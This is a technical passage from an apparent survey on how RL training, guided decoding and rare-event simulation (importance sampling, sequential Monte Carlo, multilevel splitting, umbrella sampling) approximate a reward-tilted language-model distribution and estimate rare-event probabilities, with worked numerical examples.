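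In the neon-sign test, biased guidance did badly even when judged by reward alone. Eight-particle guidance took 37 to 76 seconds per image and unguided sampling took 7 to 15, so four unguided images took less time than one guided image. The best of four unguided images scored 88.5%, compared with 77.6% for a single eight-particle image. Damped guidance with one particle adds less time and may be worth using, but a fair test has to compare it with drawing more samples.

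Sometimes the user needs to know how the outputs vary. A doctor looking at several reconstructions of one scan may want to know whether the measurement is consistent with two different readings. If both were equally likely but DPS produced one of them 99 times in 100, as it did with the two clusters, each reconstruction would fit the data well and the doctor would see almost no sign of the other reading.

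## Where trained policies and learned value functions miss the target in language models

Training and guided decoding both approximate the exact controller in language models. Training adjusts the network's weights until its next-token probabilities are close to the target's. Guided decoding keeps the weights fixed and corrects each step with a learned estimate of h. Both methods usually learn from samples, which contain few or no successes when the event is rare.

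### When no sample succeeds

In *on-policy* training, the current model repeatedly writes a batch of answers, the reward scores them, and an update makes the better answers more probable. If the model passes once in a million attempts, a batch of 1,000 answers has a 99.9% chance of containing no pass. Almost every batch therefore contains only failures, just as it would if the problem had no solution, even though the tilted distribution for the same problem at β = 0.05 passes 99.8% of the time.

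GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1, learns nothing from a batch in which every answer fails. It samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that if every answer in a group fails, the resulting *advantages* are all zero, so the reward contributes nothing to the update. The KL penalty doesn't help, because its gradient is zero while the policy still equals the reference model. With eight answers per prompt, a common choice, and a pass rate of 1%, 92% of groups contain no passing answer.

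A different reward scale does little to change this. If a failure earns −1 and the algorithm skips the subtraction, a batch of failures lowers the probability of the answers in it. But the average update towards passing answers is proportional to the probability of a pass, which is still about one in a million.

### How training favours the more common answer

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) describes how training can lose correct answers even when some samples pass. The paper studies GRPO without a KL penalty, where all correct answers have the same advantage. An answer that appears twice as often in the samples gets twice the total reinforcement, which makes it even more common. An answer whose probability is far below one over the group size rarely appears in the samples and loses probability to answers that do.

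A small example shows how strong this effect is. Suppose a model has one adjustable score per answer and gives one correct answer 2% of the time, a second correct answer 1% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. Training on the exact gradient of the pass rate raises the ratio of the correct answers' probabilities from 2:1 to 6:1 by the time half of the outputs pass, and to about 50:1 at a 99% pass rate. The tilted distribution would keep the ratio at 2:1 for every β.

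That calculation has no sampling noise. In a controlled test, Lochab and colleagues found that, with noise, GRPO collapses onto an arbitrary correct answer even if all the correct answers start out equally likely. Their remedy penalizes uneven probabilities among the correct answers. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, it raised the chance of solving a problem within 64 attempts by up to 10 percentage points.

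With a KL penalty, the model in the example can settle only at the tilted distribution, so training should eventually restore the 2 to 1 ratio, but the pull towards it is weak. Training minimizes KL(q ‖ p_β), which averages over the policy's own outputs, so an answer that the policy never gives doesn't enter the average. If the target contains two equally likely kinds of answer and the policy gives only one, the divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats. At β = 0.01 this lowers the objective by 0.007, about as much as failing seven more times in a thousand would. A network that can't represent both kinds well may do better on the objective by dropping one.

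### Collapsed policies and collapsed targets

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that variety is lost because the target itself often has only one peak. They argue that the usual description of KL(q ‖ p_β) as "mode-seeking" comes from fitting a simple shape, such as one bell curve, to a density with two peaks. A flexible model can match both peaks, and then minimizing the divergence in either direction gives the same result.

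With graded rewards, the exponential weighting is enough to cause this. At β = 0.001, described as a commonly used value, a reward 0.1 higher multiplies an answer's odds relative to another answer by about 10⁴³. With pass/fail rewards, correct answers that were rare under the reference model stay rare relative to other correct answers at any β.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents collapse, because the optimum gives every output some probability. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that no fixed penalty can prevent collapse, because a large enough gap in reward relative to β puts nearly all the probability on one strategy. These results are consistent, since a probability of 10⁻⁴³ is still positive, but only the second matters to a user. A strategy with 1% of the reference probability gets more than 99% of the target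 probability once its reward leads every other by 9.2β. At β = 0.01, that lead is only 0.092.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested their account by training Qwen2.5-3B to produce a random number, either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either. With ordinary KL regularization, all but one of the runs ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, which the reference model prefers. This result supports their account less than it appears to. Because the two answers earn the same reward, a run that gives only 1 matches the target only if the reference model almost never produces 2, and a run that gives only 2 has moved away from the target.

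The same comparison works for any two answers with equal reward. The target keeps the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the reference model, so if that ratio has changed after training, the policy has missed the target. If the ratio is unchanged, any lack of variety between the two answers comes from the target itself.

Their remedy, called MARA, changes the target. It picks a good answer z that is common under the reference model, and gives every answer y above a quality threshold the reward

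r(z) + β · (log p(z) − log p(y)).

The bonus cancels the reference model's preferences, so all good answers become equally likely. In the 1-or-2 task, many MARA runs gave both numbers about equally often. On creative questions with Qwen3-1.7B, the two versions of MARA scored 1.45 and 1.60 on a reward model not used in training, while GRPO scored 1.32, with standard errors of about 0.1. They also did better than GRPO on most measures of variety, but not on differences in meaning. When all good texts are equally likely, an idea that can be worded in more ways is still more likely to appear.

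Kruszewski and colleagues conclude the opposite, that the target is sound and the divergence is at fault. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. Their target was always the reference model conditioned on a correct proof, but they varied the divergence between KL(q ‖ target) and KL(target ‖ q). With a divergence near KL(q ‖ target), the model was more accurate on a single attempt. With one closer to KL(target ‖ q), it solved more problems within 256 attempts than models trained with any other method they tried. The target can't explain this difference, since it was the same throughout. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether the cause is the network's limited flexibility or the path training takes. Their method also gets no update from a batch in which every proof fails.

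The abstract of the 2026 version by GX-Chen and colleagues, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, is more qualified. It treats the regularizer as determining both the target and the divergence that training minimizes, but still says that common settings produce a concentrated target. The two explanations are compatible, and how much each contributes probably depends on the reward. The target explains more of the loss of diversity when rewards are graded and β is tiny, and training explains more when rewards are pass/fail.

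### Does RL only reweight what the base model could do?

Researchers often measure this loss with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. For a problem with pass rate P, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − P)ᵏ. Tilting by a pass/fail reward raises the odds of passing on every problem, so it raises pass@k for every k. If pass@k falls on the training problems, the policy has missed its target.

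After RL training, pass@k on test problems often falls when k is large. Later papers most often cite *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) for this. It concludes that the base model could already produce the reasoning that RL-trained models use, and that training often narrows the range of problems a model can solve. *What Broke & Why* (November 2026) describes the same pattern in Qwen3-14B, where RL raised pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points but lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. A drop of that size would result from losing one problem in 30, so it is weak evidence on its own.

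In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attribute the decline to overtraining, which doesn't imply a limit on what RL can teach. If one of eight attempts at a problem succeeds, the estimated pass rate is 1/8 and pass@256 is already almost 1. Further training on that problem can barely raise its pass@256, but it keeps concentrating the policy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs (passes through the training problems) and tested it on two harder benchmarks. Between epochs 5 and 20, pass@1 rose from 37.3% to 37.7% while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

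They also tracked individual problems. Early in training, the model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number. When they restricted updates to problems with no success among the eight samples, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Such updates can teach only by making failed answers less likely, which they do because each failure receives a reward of −1.

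This leaves open whether the model learned anything new, because 256 attempts are too few to show that a problem is out of reach. If the base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, it has a 2.5% chance of solving it within 256. Tilting at β = 0.1 raises the single-attempt pass rate to 69%. An evaluator would probably conclude that training had made an unsolvable problem solvable, although the tilt only reweights answers the base model could already give. A language model gives every text some probability, so any improvement could be described as reweighting, and it is more useful to ask how rare an answer can be before training fails to find it.

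Training on solutions from a stronger teacher can move that limit. Cai and colleagues had each model attempt every problem 256 times to find problems at the edge of its ability, then trained it on a few of the teacher's worked solutions before applying RL. Over three rounds and five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points, while plain RL lowered it by 0.5. Part of the gain comes from the teacher's solutions, which the plain RL runs did not have.

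The effect of RL also depends on the starting checkpoint. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that RL raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint, but mainly pass@1 when the model had first been trained on correct solutions to the same questions. The paper proposes that this earlier training left little for RL to discover.

The evidence therefore supports the claim that standard RL recipes often discard rare solutions while making common ones more reliable. It counts against the broader claim that RL can't take a model beyond what its base version could solve. Most of these experiments tested models with 14 billion parameters or fewer on mathematics.

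### Errors in the gradient of the KL penalty

A KL penalty can protect rare solutions. In the Lean experiment, GRPO with a strong penalty left only three formerly solvable problems unsolved. But the penalty works as intended only if the training code computes its gradient correctly, and code that estimates the divergence well may still estimate the gradient badly.

Let w = p(y)/q(y), the ratio of an output's probability under the reference model to its probability under the policy. Two estimates of KL(q ‖ p) are common:

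k1 = −log w and k3 = w − 1 − log w.

Averaged over the policy's own outputs, w is 1, so both have the right mean. According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), many training frameworks prefer k3, which is never negative. The code may subtract the estimate from the reward, or it may add it to the loss and differentiate it with the samples held fixed. The average gradients are then:

| Use of the estimate | Average gradient |
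|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | that of KL(q ‖ p), as intended |
| k1 in the loss | zero |
| k3 in the loss | that of KL(p ‖ q) |
| k3 in the reward | that of KL(q ‖ p) minus that of KL(p ‖ q) |

Differentiating k1 directly gives the gradient of log q, whose average under q is always zero, so the penalty adds only noise. Putting k3 in the loss penalizes the KL divergence in the opposite direction. GX-Chen and colleagues, citing Tang and Munos, note that GRPO may have done this by accident. With k3 in the reward, the gradients of the two KL divergences nearly cancel while the policy is close to the reference model, so the penalty has almost no effect.

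Penalizing the opposite divergence changes the target. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the new optimum,

β · p(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where the constant Λ makes the total come to one. For the problem that the reference model solves once in a thousand attempts, the intended target at β = 0.2 passes 13% of the time. The optimum under the opposite penalty passes 80% of the time. KL(p ‖ q) averages over the reference model's outputs, which are nearly all failures, so it charges little for making a rare success common. A developer who chose β to keep the model close to the reference would get a much larger change than intended.

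*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) gives an estimator that avoids the problem by treating log(q/p) as a fixed number and differentiating only the probability of the sample. Long texts need another correction because an early token also affects how far later tokens diverge, and code that penalizes each token separately omits this effect. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* includes the later divergence when it assigns credit to a token. In its tests on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, k1 worked better than k3, because k3 is never negative and so can't distinguish helpful deviations from harmful ones.

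### How small errors in h compound

Guided decoding avoids training the policy but needs an estimate ĥ of h at every prefix. To get this estimate, developers often train a second network, called a *process verifier* or value function, to predict the final weight exp(r/β) from a partial text. The sampler then uses ĥ in place of h in the next-token rule.

The intermediate values of the exact h cancel when the step probabilities of a text are multiplied together, but those of an estimate usually don't. If each step makes a text's probability too high by a factor of 1.05, then after 100 steps it is too high by a factor of 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 130.

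*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which this happens even though ĥ is always close to h. A model writes the letters a, b and c with equal probability, and a text passes if it contains no c. The exact rule chooses a and b equally often. Suppose ĥ is 5% too high whenever the last letter is an a, and exact otherwise. In a 100-letter text, plain guidance then makes the all-a text 130 times as likely as the all-b text. The total variation distance from the target is about 0.1 at 100 letters and 0.8 at 10,000.

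In the paper's second example, each token is 0 or 1, and the target gives 1s a probability of 73%. The estimated value of a prefix is the correct value for that prefix without its last token. This estimate is always within a factor of two of the correct value for the full prefix. But it is the same for both possible next tokens, so guidance has no effect and the sampler produces 1s half the time.

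Errors don't compound if ĥ is the exact h-function of some other reward, because the intermediate values cancel and only the errors at the two ends of the text remain. Ordinary regression doesn't force a network to satisfy this condition.

### Backtracking as a random walk

Rohatgi and colleagues' remedy, VGB, lets the sampler delete tokens. At each step, the sampler stays at its current prefix x with probability 1/2, a standard way to make the walk converge. Otherwise, it either adds a token v, with weight p(v | x) · ĥ(xv), or removes the last token, with weight ĥ(x), choosing among these moves in proportion to their weights. VGB generalizes a random walk that Sinclair and Jerrum introduced in 1989 to turn approximate counting into approximate sampling.

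The weights make the walk reversible. In the long run, it moves from x to xv as often as it moves back, at a rate proportional to p(xv) · ĥ(xv). A finished text y has only one neighbour, so the walk visits it in proportion to p(y) · ĥ(y). If the sampler uses the true reward for finished texts, this equals p(y) · exp(r(y)/β), the tilted distribution up to a constant. Errors in ĥ at unfinished prefixes change how much time the walk spends there, but not the relative frequencies of finished texts. Backtracking also lets the sampler remove a bad token that shows up only in the next estimate.

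The main guarantee assumes that ĥ is within a factor 1 + ε of h at every prefix. For a text of H tokens, the walk takes on the order of H²(1 + ε)⁴ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, to get close to its long-run distribution. It ends on a finished text with probability at least 1/(8(1 + ε)H), so the user has to run it repeatedly, for a total of about H³ steps. A known refinement reduces this to H². For 100 tokens, the refined method takes ten thousand steps, ignoring constants, compared with 100 for plain guidance. In the three-letter example, drawing whole texts until one passes would take about 4 × 10¹⁷ attempts.

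A learned ĥ may be badly wrong at a few prefixes, so Rohatgi and colleagues also prove a weaker result that requires only a small average error over prefixes from the target distribution. Their method then needs on the order of H⁵ steps, and the result guarantees only that most of the target's outputs don't become too improbable. They show that a small average error over the reference model's prefixes isn't enough for any efficient method. This seriously limits the result for rare events, because developers usually train ĥ on the reference model's samples, which seldom include the prefixes that lead to success.

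In the experiments, the walk stopped at the first finished text. This saves time but can bias the result, as Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge. The bias can be small. In the three-letter example with exact final rewards, stopping early makes the all-a text about 1.2 times as likely as the all-b text.

On the three-letter task with a trained ĥ, VGB stayed closer to the target than plain guidance did, and its advantage grew with length. On nested brackets, it combined accuracy and variety better than methods that choose among several candidate blocks of tokens, with a similar number of model calls. When Qwen-2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB reduced the error in the distribution of test-case lengths from 92 to 70 and did about as well as plain guidance on two other measures. A language-model judge rated VGB's sentences without the letter "e" as more coherent than those produced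 by masking. These tasks are small, and VGB usually needed more computation than plain guidance.

### Learnable Chernoff Baselines

Even with a perfect h, the sampler must still apply it at each step. A model that writes one token at a time can list every possible next token, but a diffusion language model revises many tokens at once and has too many possible next states to list. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with rejection sampling, which needs only samples from the reference model.

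Let u = log ĥ, and suppose that r/β always lies between −B and B. The basic scheme proposes a next state from the reference model and accepts it with probability exp(u − B), repeating until it accepts one. This samples exactly from the estimated controller, but may need up to exp(2B) proposals per step on average. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and β = 0.2, then B is 5 and exp(2B) is about 22,000.

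Most of this work is wasted when no possible next state has a value near B. The method therefore replaces B with a baseline that depends on the current state, and accepts every proposal whose value exceeds it. For example, if the next values of u are normally distributed with mean −2 and standard deviation 0.3, the sampler needs about 1,050 proposals for one step with B = 5, but only about two with a baseline of −1.3, which 1% of proposals exceed.

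The error comes from proposals above the baseline, because the sampler accepts them no more often than those exactly at it. The user sets a limit δ on how often this may happen. A network learns the general level b of the baseline, and the Chernoff bound, a standard limit on the probability of extreme values, supplies a margin to add to it:

(1/λ) · (log(1/δ) + log E[exp(λ(u − b))]),

where λ > 0 is adjustable. A smaller δ gives a higher baseline and so more proposals. If the values u have light enough tails, the total variation distance from exact rejection sampling is roughly δ times the number of steps, multiplied by a factor that grows slowly as δ shrinks.

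In a two-dimensional test, the method reached the same alignment as best-of-N with one seventh of the calls to the reference model, and the same alignment as full rejection sampling with about one twelfth. With a diffusion language model, it needed 20–40% fewer calls than best-of-N.

This guarantee applies to the distance to the process that ĥ defines, which may itself be far from the target. Madhow and colleagues bound that second gap by exp(2B)/2 times the square root of the summed squared errors in u, averaged under the reference model. With B = 5 and 100 steps, the bound is uninformative unless the typical error per step is below about 0.00001. The baselines speed up sampling but don't correct ĥ, and the method never undoes a step.

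## What rare-event simulation says about reliable estimates

A trained policy can earn a high reward while missing part of its target distribution, and a probability estimated from its samples is then wrong. Researchers who simulate rare events have worked out how each kind of error affects the estimate, and have found cases in which the usual warning signs do not appear.

### The proposal with no variance

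To estimate P(A) by importance sampling, we average the weights p(y)/q(y) over draws from the proposal q, counting outputs outside A as zero. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how much the weights vary.

If q is the conditioned distribution p(· | A), every output lies in A and every weight equals P(A), so a single draw gives P(A) exactly. But calculating the weight requires q(y), which itself depends on P(A). Blumenthal and colleagues note that the ideal control is generally unknown but gives practical samplers a target.

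To measure how far a proposal falls short of it, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance into two parts. Let q(A) be the share of the proposal's samples that land in the event. With N samples, the variance of the estimate divided by P(A)² is

(1/N) · [(1 − q(A))/q(A) + χ²/q(A)],

where

χ² = E_{q(· | A)}[(p(y | A)/q(y | A) − 1)²].

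The first term is the cost of samples that miss the event. The second is the cost of distortion within it, and it is zero if the proposal makes every output in A more probable by the same factor. For an event with probability 10⁻⁹, the formula gives:

| Proposal | q(A) | χ² | Draws for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 10⁻⁹ | 0 | 10¹¹ |
| Rarely hits, no distortion | 0.01 | 0 | 9,900 |
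| Hits half the time, some distortion | 0.5 | 1 | 300 |
| Always hits, heavy distortion | 1 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Conditioned distribution | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A proposal that hits the event once in a hundred draws can therefore be ten times as efficient as one that always hits it. Tilting by a pass/fail reward gives χ² = 0 at every β, because it keeps the passing outputs in their original proportions. If β is set so that half the samples pass, 100 draws are enough when Z is known. If Z is unknown, the estimate described earlier, which uses the odds of passing, needs 400.

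### What the KL penalty pays for

Yang and colleagues also split the KL divergence that alignment penalizes. Writing Aᶜ for the outputs outside A,

KL(q ‖ p) = q(A) · log(q(A)/P(A)) + (1 − q(A)) · log((1 − q(A))/(1 − P(A)))
+ q(A) · KL(q(· | A) ‖ p(· | A))
+ (1 − q(A)) · KL(q(· | Aᶜ) ‖ p(· | Aᶜ)).

The first line is the KL penalty for changing how often the event happens. The second and third lines measure distortion inside and outside the event. A pass/fail reward depends only on q(A), so distortion does not increase the reward, and both of those lines are zero at the optimum.

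This gives a simple test for a policy trained with KL regularization. On the problem that the reference model solves once in a thousand attempts, a policy that succeeds 96% of the time needs a divergence of at least 6.4 nats. If its measured divergence is 9 nats, the other 2.6 are distortion. Nearly all of that distortion is in how the policy distributes probability among correct answers, unless its distribution over wrong answers has changed drastically. A policy that kept only 7% of the reference model's correct answers, by probability, and dropped the rest would have about that much distortion.

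Small losses barely raise KL(q ‖ p), though. If the policy drops a kind of answer that makes up 5% of the correct ones, KL(q ‖ p) rises by only 0.05 nats. It can also stay small while χ² becomes very large, because χ² averages over what the target produces, while KL(q ‖ p) averages over what the policy produces.

The three-token puzzle shows that a policy can always answer correctly and still be a bad proposal for estimating the pass rate. The reference model answers correctly 0.299% of the time. A third of its right answers open with "Clearly" and two thirds with "Suppose". Consider a policy that is always right but opens with "Clearly" only once in 10,000 texts, with the other right answers in their original proportions. Its divergence from the reference model is 6.2 nats, compared with 5.8 for exact conditioning. At β = 0.01, the extra 0.4 nats lower the objective by only 0.004. But χ²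 is about 1,100, so estimating the pass rate to within 10% takes 110,000 draws from this policy, compared with 33,000 from the reference model.

Yang and colleagues still penalize KL(q ‖ p) when they train proposals, because they can measure it. The proposal rarely draws the outputs that contribute most to χ², so a χ² estimate from a batch of its samples usually misses them and is too small.

### The sample size grows exponentially with KL

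*The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2018) shows that a given proposal needs roughly exp(KL(target ‖ proposal)) draws. More precisely, if the logarithm of the weight typically varies by s around its average under the target, then exp(KL + a few s) draws are enough and exp(KL − a few s) are too few. For estimating a rare probability P(A) with a small relative error, the target is p(· | A). If the proposal is the reference model itself, the divergence is −log P(A), and the rule gives the familiar 1/P(A) draws.

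Small errors per token add up quickly under this rule. If the target and the proposal differ by 0.1 nats per token, a 200-token text has a divergence of 20 nats, which requires about 500 million samples. The variance grows at least as fast, since χ² for the whole distribution is never less than exp(KL) − 1. Hartmann and Richter (2021) derive bounds on the relative error that explain this fragility, and apply the approach to whole paths of a random process as well as single outputs.

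Chatterjee and Diaconis illustrate the rare-event version with the chance of at least 90 heads in 100 fair coin flips. They incorrectly give a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁵ and a required sample size of about 10²⁸ even with the best biased coin. The probability is 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, and the target's divergence from a coin that lands heads 90% of the time is only 1.6 nats. About 500 runs of 100 flips with that coin are enough to estimate the probability to within 10%.

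The bias also doesn't have to be exactly right. The probability of getting at least 70 heads in 100 flips of a fair coin is 4 in 100,000. Estimating it with a 10% error takes 390 draws with a 70% coin, 4,700 with a 60% coin and 7,400 with an 80% coin, compared with 2.5 million with a fair one. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025) studies this situation in general, including biases weaker than the ideal one.

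### A tilt that finds one route and misses another

Missing a route to the event damages the estimate far more than getting the strength wrong. If we widen the event to "at least 70 heads or at most 29", its probability becomes 5.5 × 10⁻⁵. The high side contributes 71% of that, so a 70% coin still looks like a sensible proposal. But that coin would produce 29 heads or fewer only about once in 3 × 10¹⁶ draws, and such a draw would have a weight in the hundreds of billions.

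| Proposal | Draws for a 10% error |
|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1.8 million |
| 70% coin | 6 × 10¹⁷ |
| 70% coin for 90% of draws, fair coin for the rest | 5.3 million |
| 70% coin for half the draws, 30% coin for the rest | 480 |

Glasserman and Wang (1997), in *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities*, proved that tilts chosen by the standard theory can fail like this. In their examples, as the event becomes rarer, the variance can fall more slowly than that of plain sampling, or rise, or even be infinite. In every example, the event can happen in more than one way, and the standard tilt follows only the most likely one. *Efficient large deviation estimation based on importance sampling* (2020) concludes that a proposal that makes the rare event typical isn't necessarily a good one.

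*Efficient importance sampling for Monte Carlo evaluation of exceedance probabilities* addresses this with a mixture of tilts, as in the last row of the table. Building the mixture requires knowing the routes in advance. If they are unknown, drawing a tenth of the samples from the reference model still keeps every weight at or below 10, so the estimate never needs more than about ten times as many draws as plain sampling.

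### Why the usual diagnostics miss this

Someone who took 10,000 draws from the 70% coin would almost certainly not notice the error. The estimate would be 3.9 × 10⁻⁵, about 29% too low, but its apparent standard error would be only 2%.

The most common check on the weights is the effective sample size,

(Σw)² / Σw²,

which equals the number of samples when all the weights are equal. In the long run, its ratio to the number of event samples approaches 1/(1 + χ²) when one counts only outputs in A. For the puzzle policy that neglects "Clearly", 1,000 samples are really worth about one. But a batch of 1,000 contains no "Clearly" text 90% of the time. All the weights are then equal, the measured effective sample size is a perfect 1,000, and the estimated pass rate is 0.2%, a third too low. Most other batches contain one "Clearly" text, whose weight is so large that the estimate jumps to 1.2%,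 four times too high. The average over many batches is correct, though hardly any single batch is.

Yang and colleagues use the effective sample size only as coarse feedback during training. They raise the KL penalty when the effective sample size falls below a target, and they say that a high value can't guarantee that the sampling hasn't missed any routes. Estimated variances have the same weakness. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that, however bad the proposal, the estimated variance will probably drop below any given tolerance by a sample size that depends only on the tolerance. Their bound on that sample size is astronomically large, so the theorem shows a weakness in principle. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) analyses a case closer to practice, where the variance blows up because of extreme samples that a moderate batch almost never contains.

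As an alternative, Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest averaging the largest weight's share of the total over repeated batches and accepting the estimate if the average is below about 0.01. For the puzzle policy with batches of 1,000, the average is about 0.08, so the check correctly rejects the estimate. But it takes dozens of batches to measure this average, and if "Clearly" appeared once in a billion texts, no feasible number of batches would reveal the problem. Chatterjee and Diaconis give a similar counterexample, in which a single point holds half the target's probability and the proposal seldom draws it.

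### Sequential Monte Carlo with twists

Importance sampling waits until a text is finished before weighting it. Sequential Monte Carlo does so after every token, which lets it abandon poor beginnings early. Zhao and colleagues guide it with a learned twist ĥ, their name for an estimate of the h-function. The method keeps K partial texts and repeats four steps:

1. Extend each partial text x with a token v drawn from a proposal q(v | x).
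2. Give it the weight p(v | x)/q(v | x) · ĥ(xv)/ĥ(x). For the last token, replace ĥ(xv) with the true exp(r/β), or with 1 or 0 for a hard event.
3. Record the average of the K weights.
4. Draw K texts from the current set, with replacement, in proportion to their weights. Promising texts get copied and poor ones disappear.

Multiplying the recorded averages together gives an unbiased estimate of Z, however inaccurate the twists are.

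In the puzzle, let K be 1,000, the proposal be the reference model, and the twist be the exact chance of a right answer, except that ĥ(∅) = 1. About 990 texts open with "Clearly", each with weight 0.001, and 10 open with "Suppose", each with weight 0.2. The average weight is 0.00299, which already equals the reference model's chance of a right answer. Resampling leaves about 331 "Clearly" texts and 669 "Suppose" texts. By the end, about 170 texts contain a right answer, compared with three among 1,000 ordinary samples.

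The method can copy only what it has drawn. With K = 50, there is a 60% chance that no text opens with "Suppose", and later steps can't bring it back. A better proposal chooses v in proportion to p(v | x) · ĥ(xv), which is the rule of plain guided decoding. The weight is then

Σ_v p(v | x) · ĥ(xv) / ĥ(x),

whichever token comes up. It equals 1 if ĥ satisfies the recursion for h at x. Otherwise it records the size of the violation, which is the very error that compounds in plain guided decoding, and resampling can then correct for it.

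Zhao and colleagues train the twists by comparing prefixes of outputs from the target with prefixes sampled under the current twists, and adjusting ĥ until the two match. They minimize KL(target ‖ twisted distribution) at each length, so that the sampler is less likely to discard prefixes that would have ended well. This requires at least approximate samples from the target. For a pass/fail event, these are outputs that pass, and Yang and colleagues point out that finding them can be as hard as the original problem.

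### Trapping log Z between two bounds

Because the logarithm curves downwards, the log of an unbiased estimate of Z is, on average, a lower bound on log Z. Zhao and colleagues obtain an upper bound on average by placing one exact sample from the target among the K texts and keeping at least one copy of it through each resampling step. The rest of the method is unchanged.

Both bounds approach log Z as K grows. At any fixed K, the gap between them is an upper bound on the sum of the KL divergences, in both directions, between the method's output distribution and the target.

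The bounds also work for ordinary importance sampling, which is the same method without resampling, and they reveal the flaw in the puzzle policy. With batches of 1,000, the lower and upper bounds correspond to pass rates of 0.24% and 0.41%, and the true rate is 0.299%. The planted sample opens with "Clearly" a third of the time, and its enormous weight in those cases shows that the policy samples that opening far too rarely.

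Once log Z is known, the earlier identity for the objective gives a trained policy's divergence KL(q ‖ p_β) from the tilted distribution. The divergence in the other direction is

KL(p_β ‖ q) = E_{p_β}[log(p(y)/q(y)) + r(y)/β] − log Z.

This is the one that reveals missing routes, and it requires samples from the target. Rejection sampling supplies them if the event isn't too rare. For some tasks, such as filling in the middle of a text, one can also let the reference model write a whole passage and treat its ending as the given condition. The earlier part is then an exact sample from the model conditioned on that ending.

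### The same method for diffusion models

*Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues, 2026) weights the paths of a guided diffusion sampler. At each step, a path's log weight changes by the increase in the guidance reward, minus a correction for the push from guidance. The correction uses the gradient the sampler has already calculated and the noise it has already drawn, so the weights need no extra network calls.

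The estimated probability is provably unbiased for any choice of guidance, and a bad choice only raises the variance. Without resampling, and with the event itself as the final weight, the relative variance is χ²/N, where N is the number of simulated paths and χ² is the divergence of the ideal path distribution from the guided one. Doob's transitions minimize this variance. The remaining variance comes from the starting noise, and it vanishes when that noise is independent of the finished output, as it is under a memoryless schedule.

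Unbiased here means correct on average for the distribution the sampler produces with its finite number of steps. If the model has learned the tails of its training data badly, the estimate will reproduce that error.

### Multilevel splitting

Splitting replaces one rare event with a chain of fairly common ones. If a score s(y) measures how close an output is to the event, and the event is s(y) ≥ c, then for rising levels L₁ < L₂ < … < c, P(A) is the product

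P(s ≥ L₁) · P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) · … · P(s ≥ c | s ≥ the last level).

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) builds on the adaptive version, which uses a population of samples to choose the levels. The method sets each level at a score that only a chosen fraction of the samples exceed, discards the others, and copies the survivors to restore the population. It then alters the copies at random, rejecting any change that lowers a copy's score below the current level, so that the copies spread out over the region above it.

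Nine levels that each keep a tenth of the samples are enough to estimate a probability of 10⁻⁹. If the samples at each level were independent, the relative variance would be about 81/N, where N is the number of samples per level. A relative error of 10% would then require about 8,100 samples per level, or about 73,000 in total, plus the computation needed to alter them.

Multilevel splitting needs a score that increases as outputs get closer to failure. "The agent deleted the database" is either true or false, and a score that stays at zero until the deletion provides no intermediate levels. The score also has to rank outputs well, because if most outputs just above an early level don't lead to the failure, the population fills up with them. *A large deviations perspective on the efficiency of multilevel splitting*, by Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues, shows that the levels must be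 consistent with the most likely path to the event, and that even then the method often falls short of the best possible efficiency.

Parulekar and Liu apply splitting to a different random quantity, the prompt. They estimate how often a random prompt makes a given token the model's top choice, and they alter the network's internal activations instead of the text. Activations are continuous, so gradients can guide the changes. But the method samples from a distribution fitted to real activations, so its estimates are guaranteed to be unbiased only to the extent that the fit is accurate.

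### Umbrella sampling

A single strong tilt can be too far from the reference model to give reliable weights. Suppose rewards follow a standard bell curve and the event is a reward above 6, which has a probability of about 10⁻⁹. The tilt that centres the rewards on 6 is 18 nats away from the reference distribution, and exp(18) is about 66 million. If we use seven distributions, centred on the whole numbers from 0 to 6, neighbours are only half a nat apart. Each pair of neighbours overlaps enough for us to estimate the ratio of their partition functions, and these ratios link the last tilt back to the reference model.

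Dorman and colleagues apply this idea, umbrella sampling, to language models. They pool the samples from all the tilts and treat them as draws from one mixture. If a share α_j of the samples comes from the tilt with coefficient β_j and partition function Z_j, each output has the weight

w(y) = 1 / Σ_j α_j · exp(r(y)/β_j)/Z_j.

The Z_j are unknown, but each is also an average of exp(r/β_j), which we can estimate from the weighted samples. This gives as many equations as unknowns, and a program solves them together.

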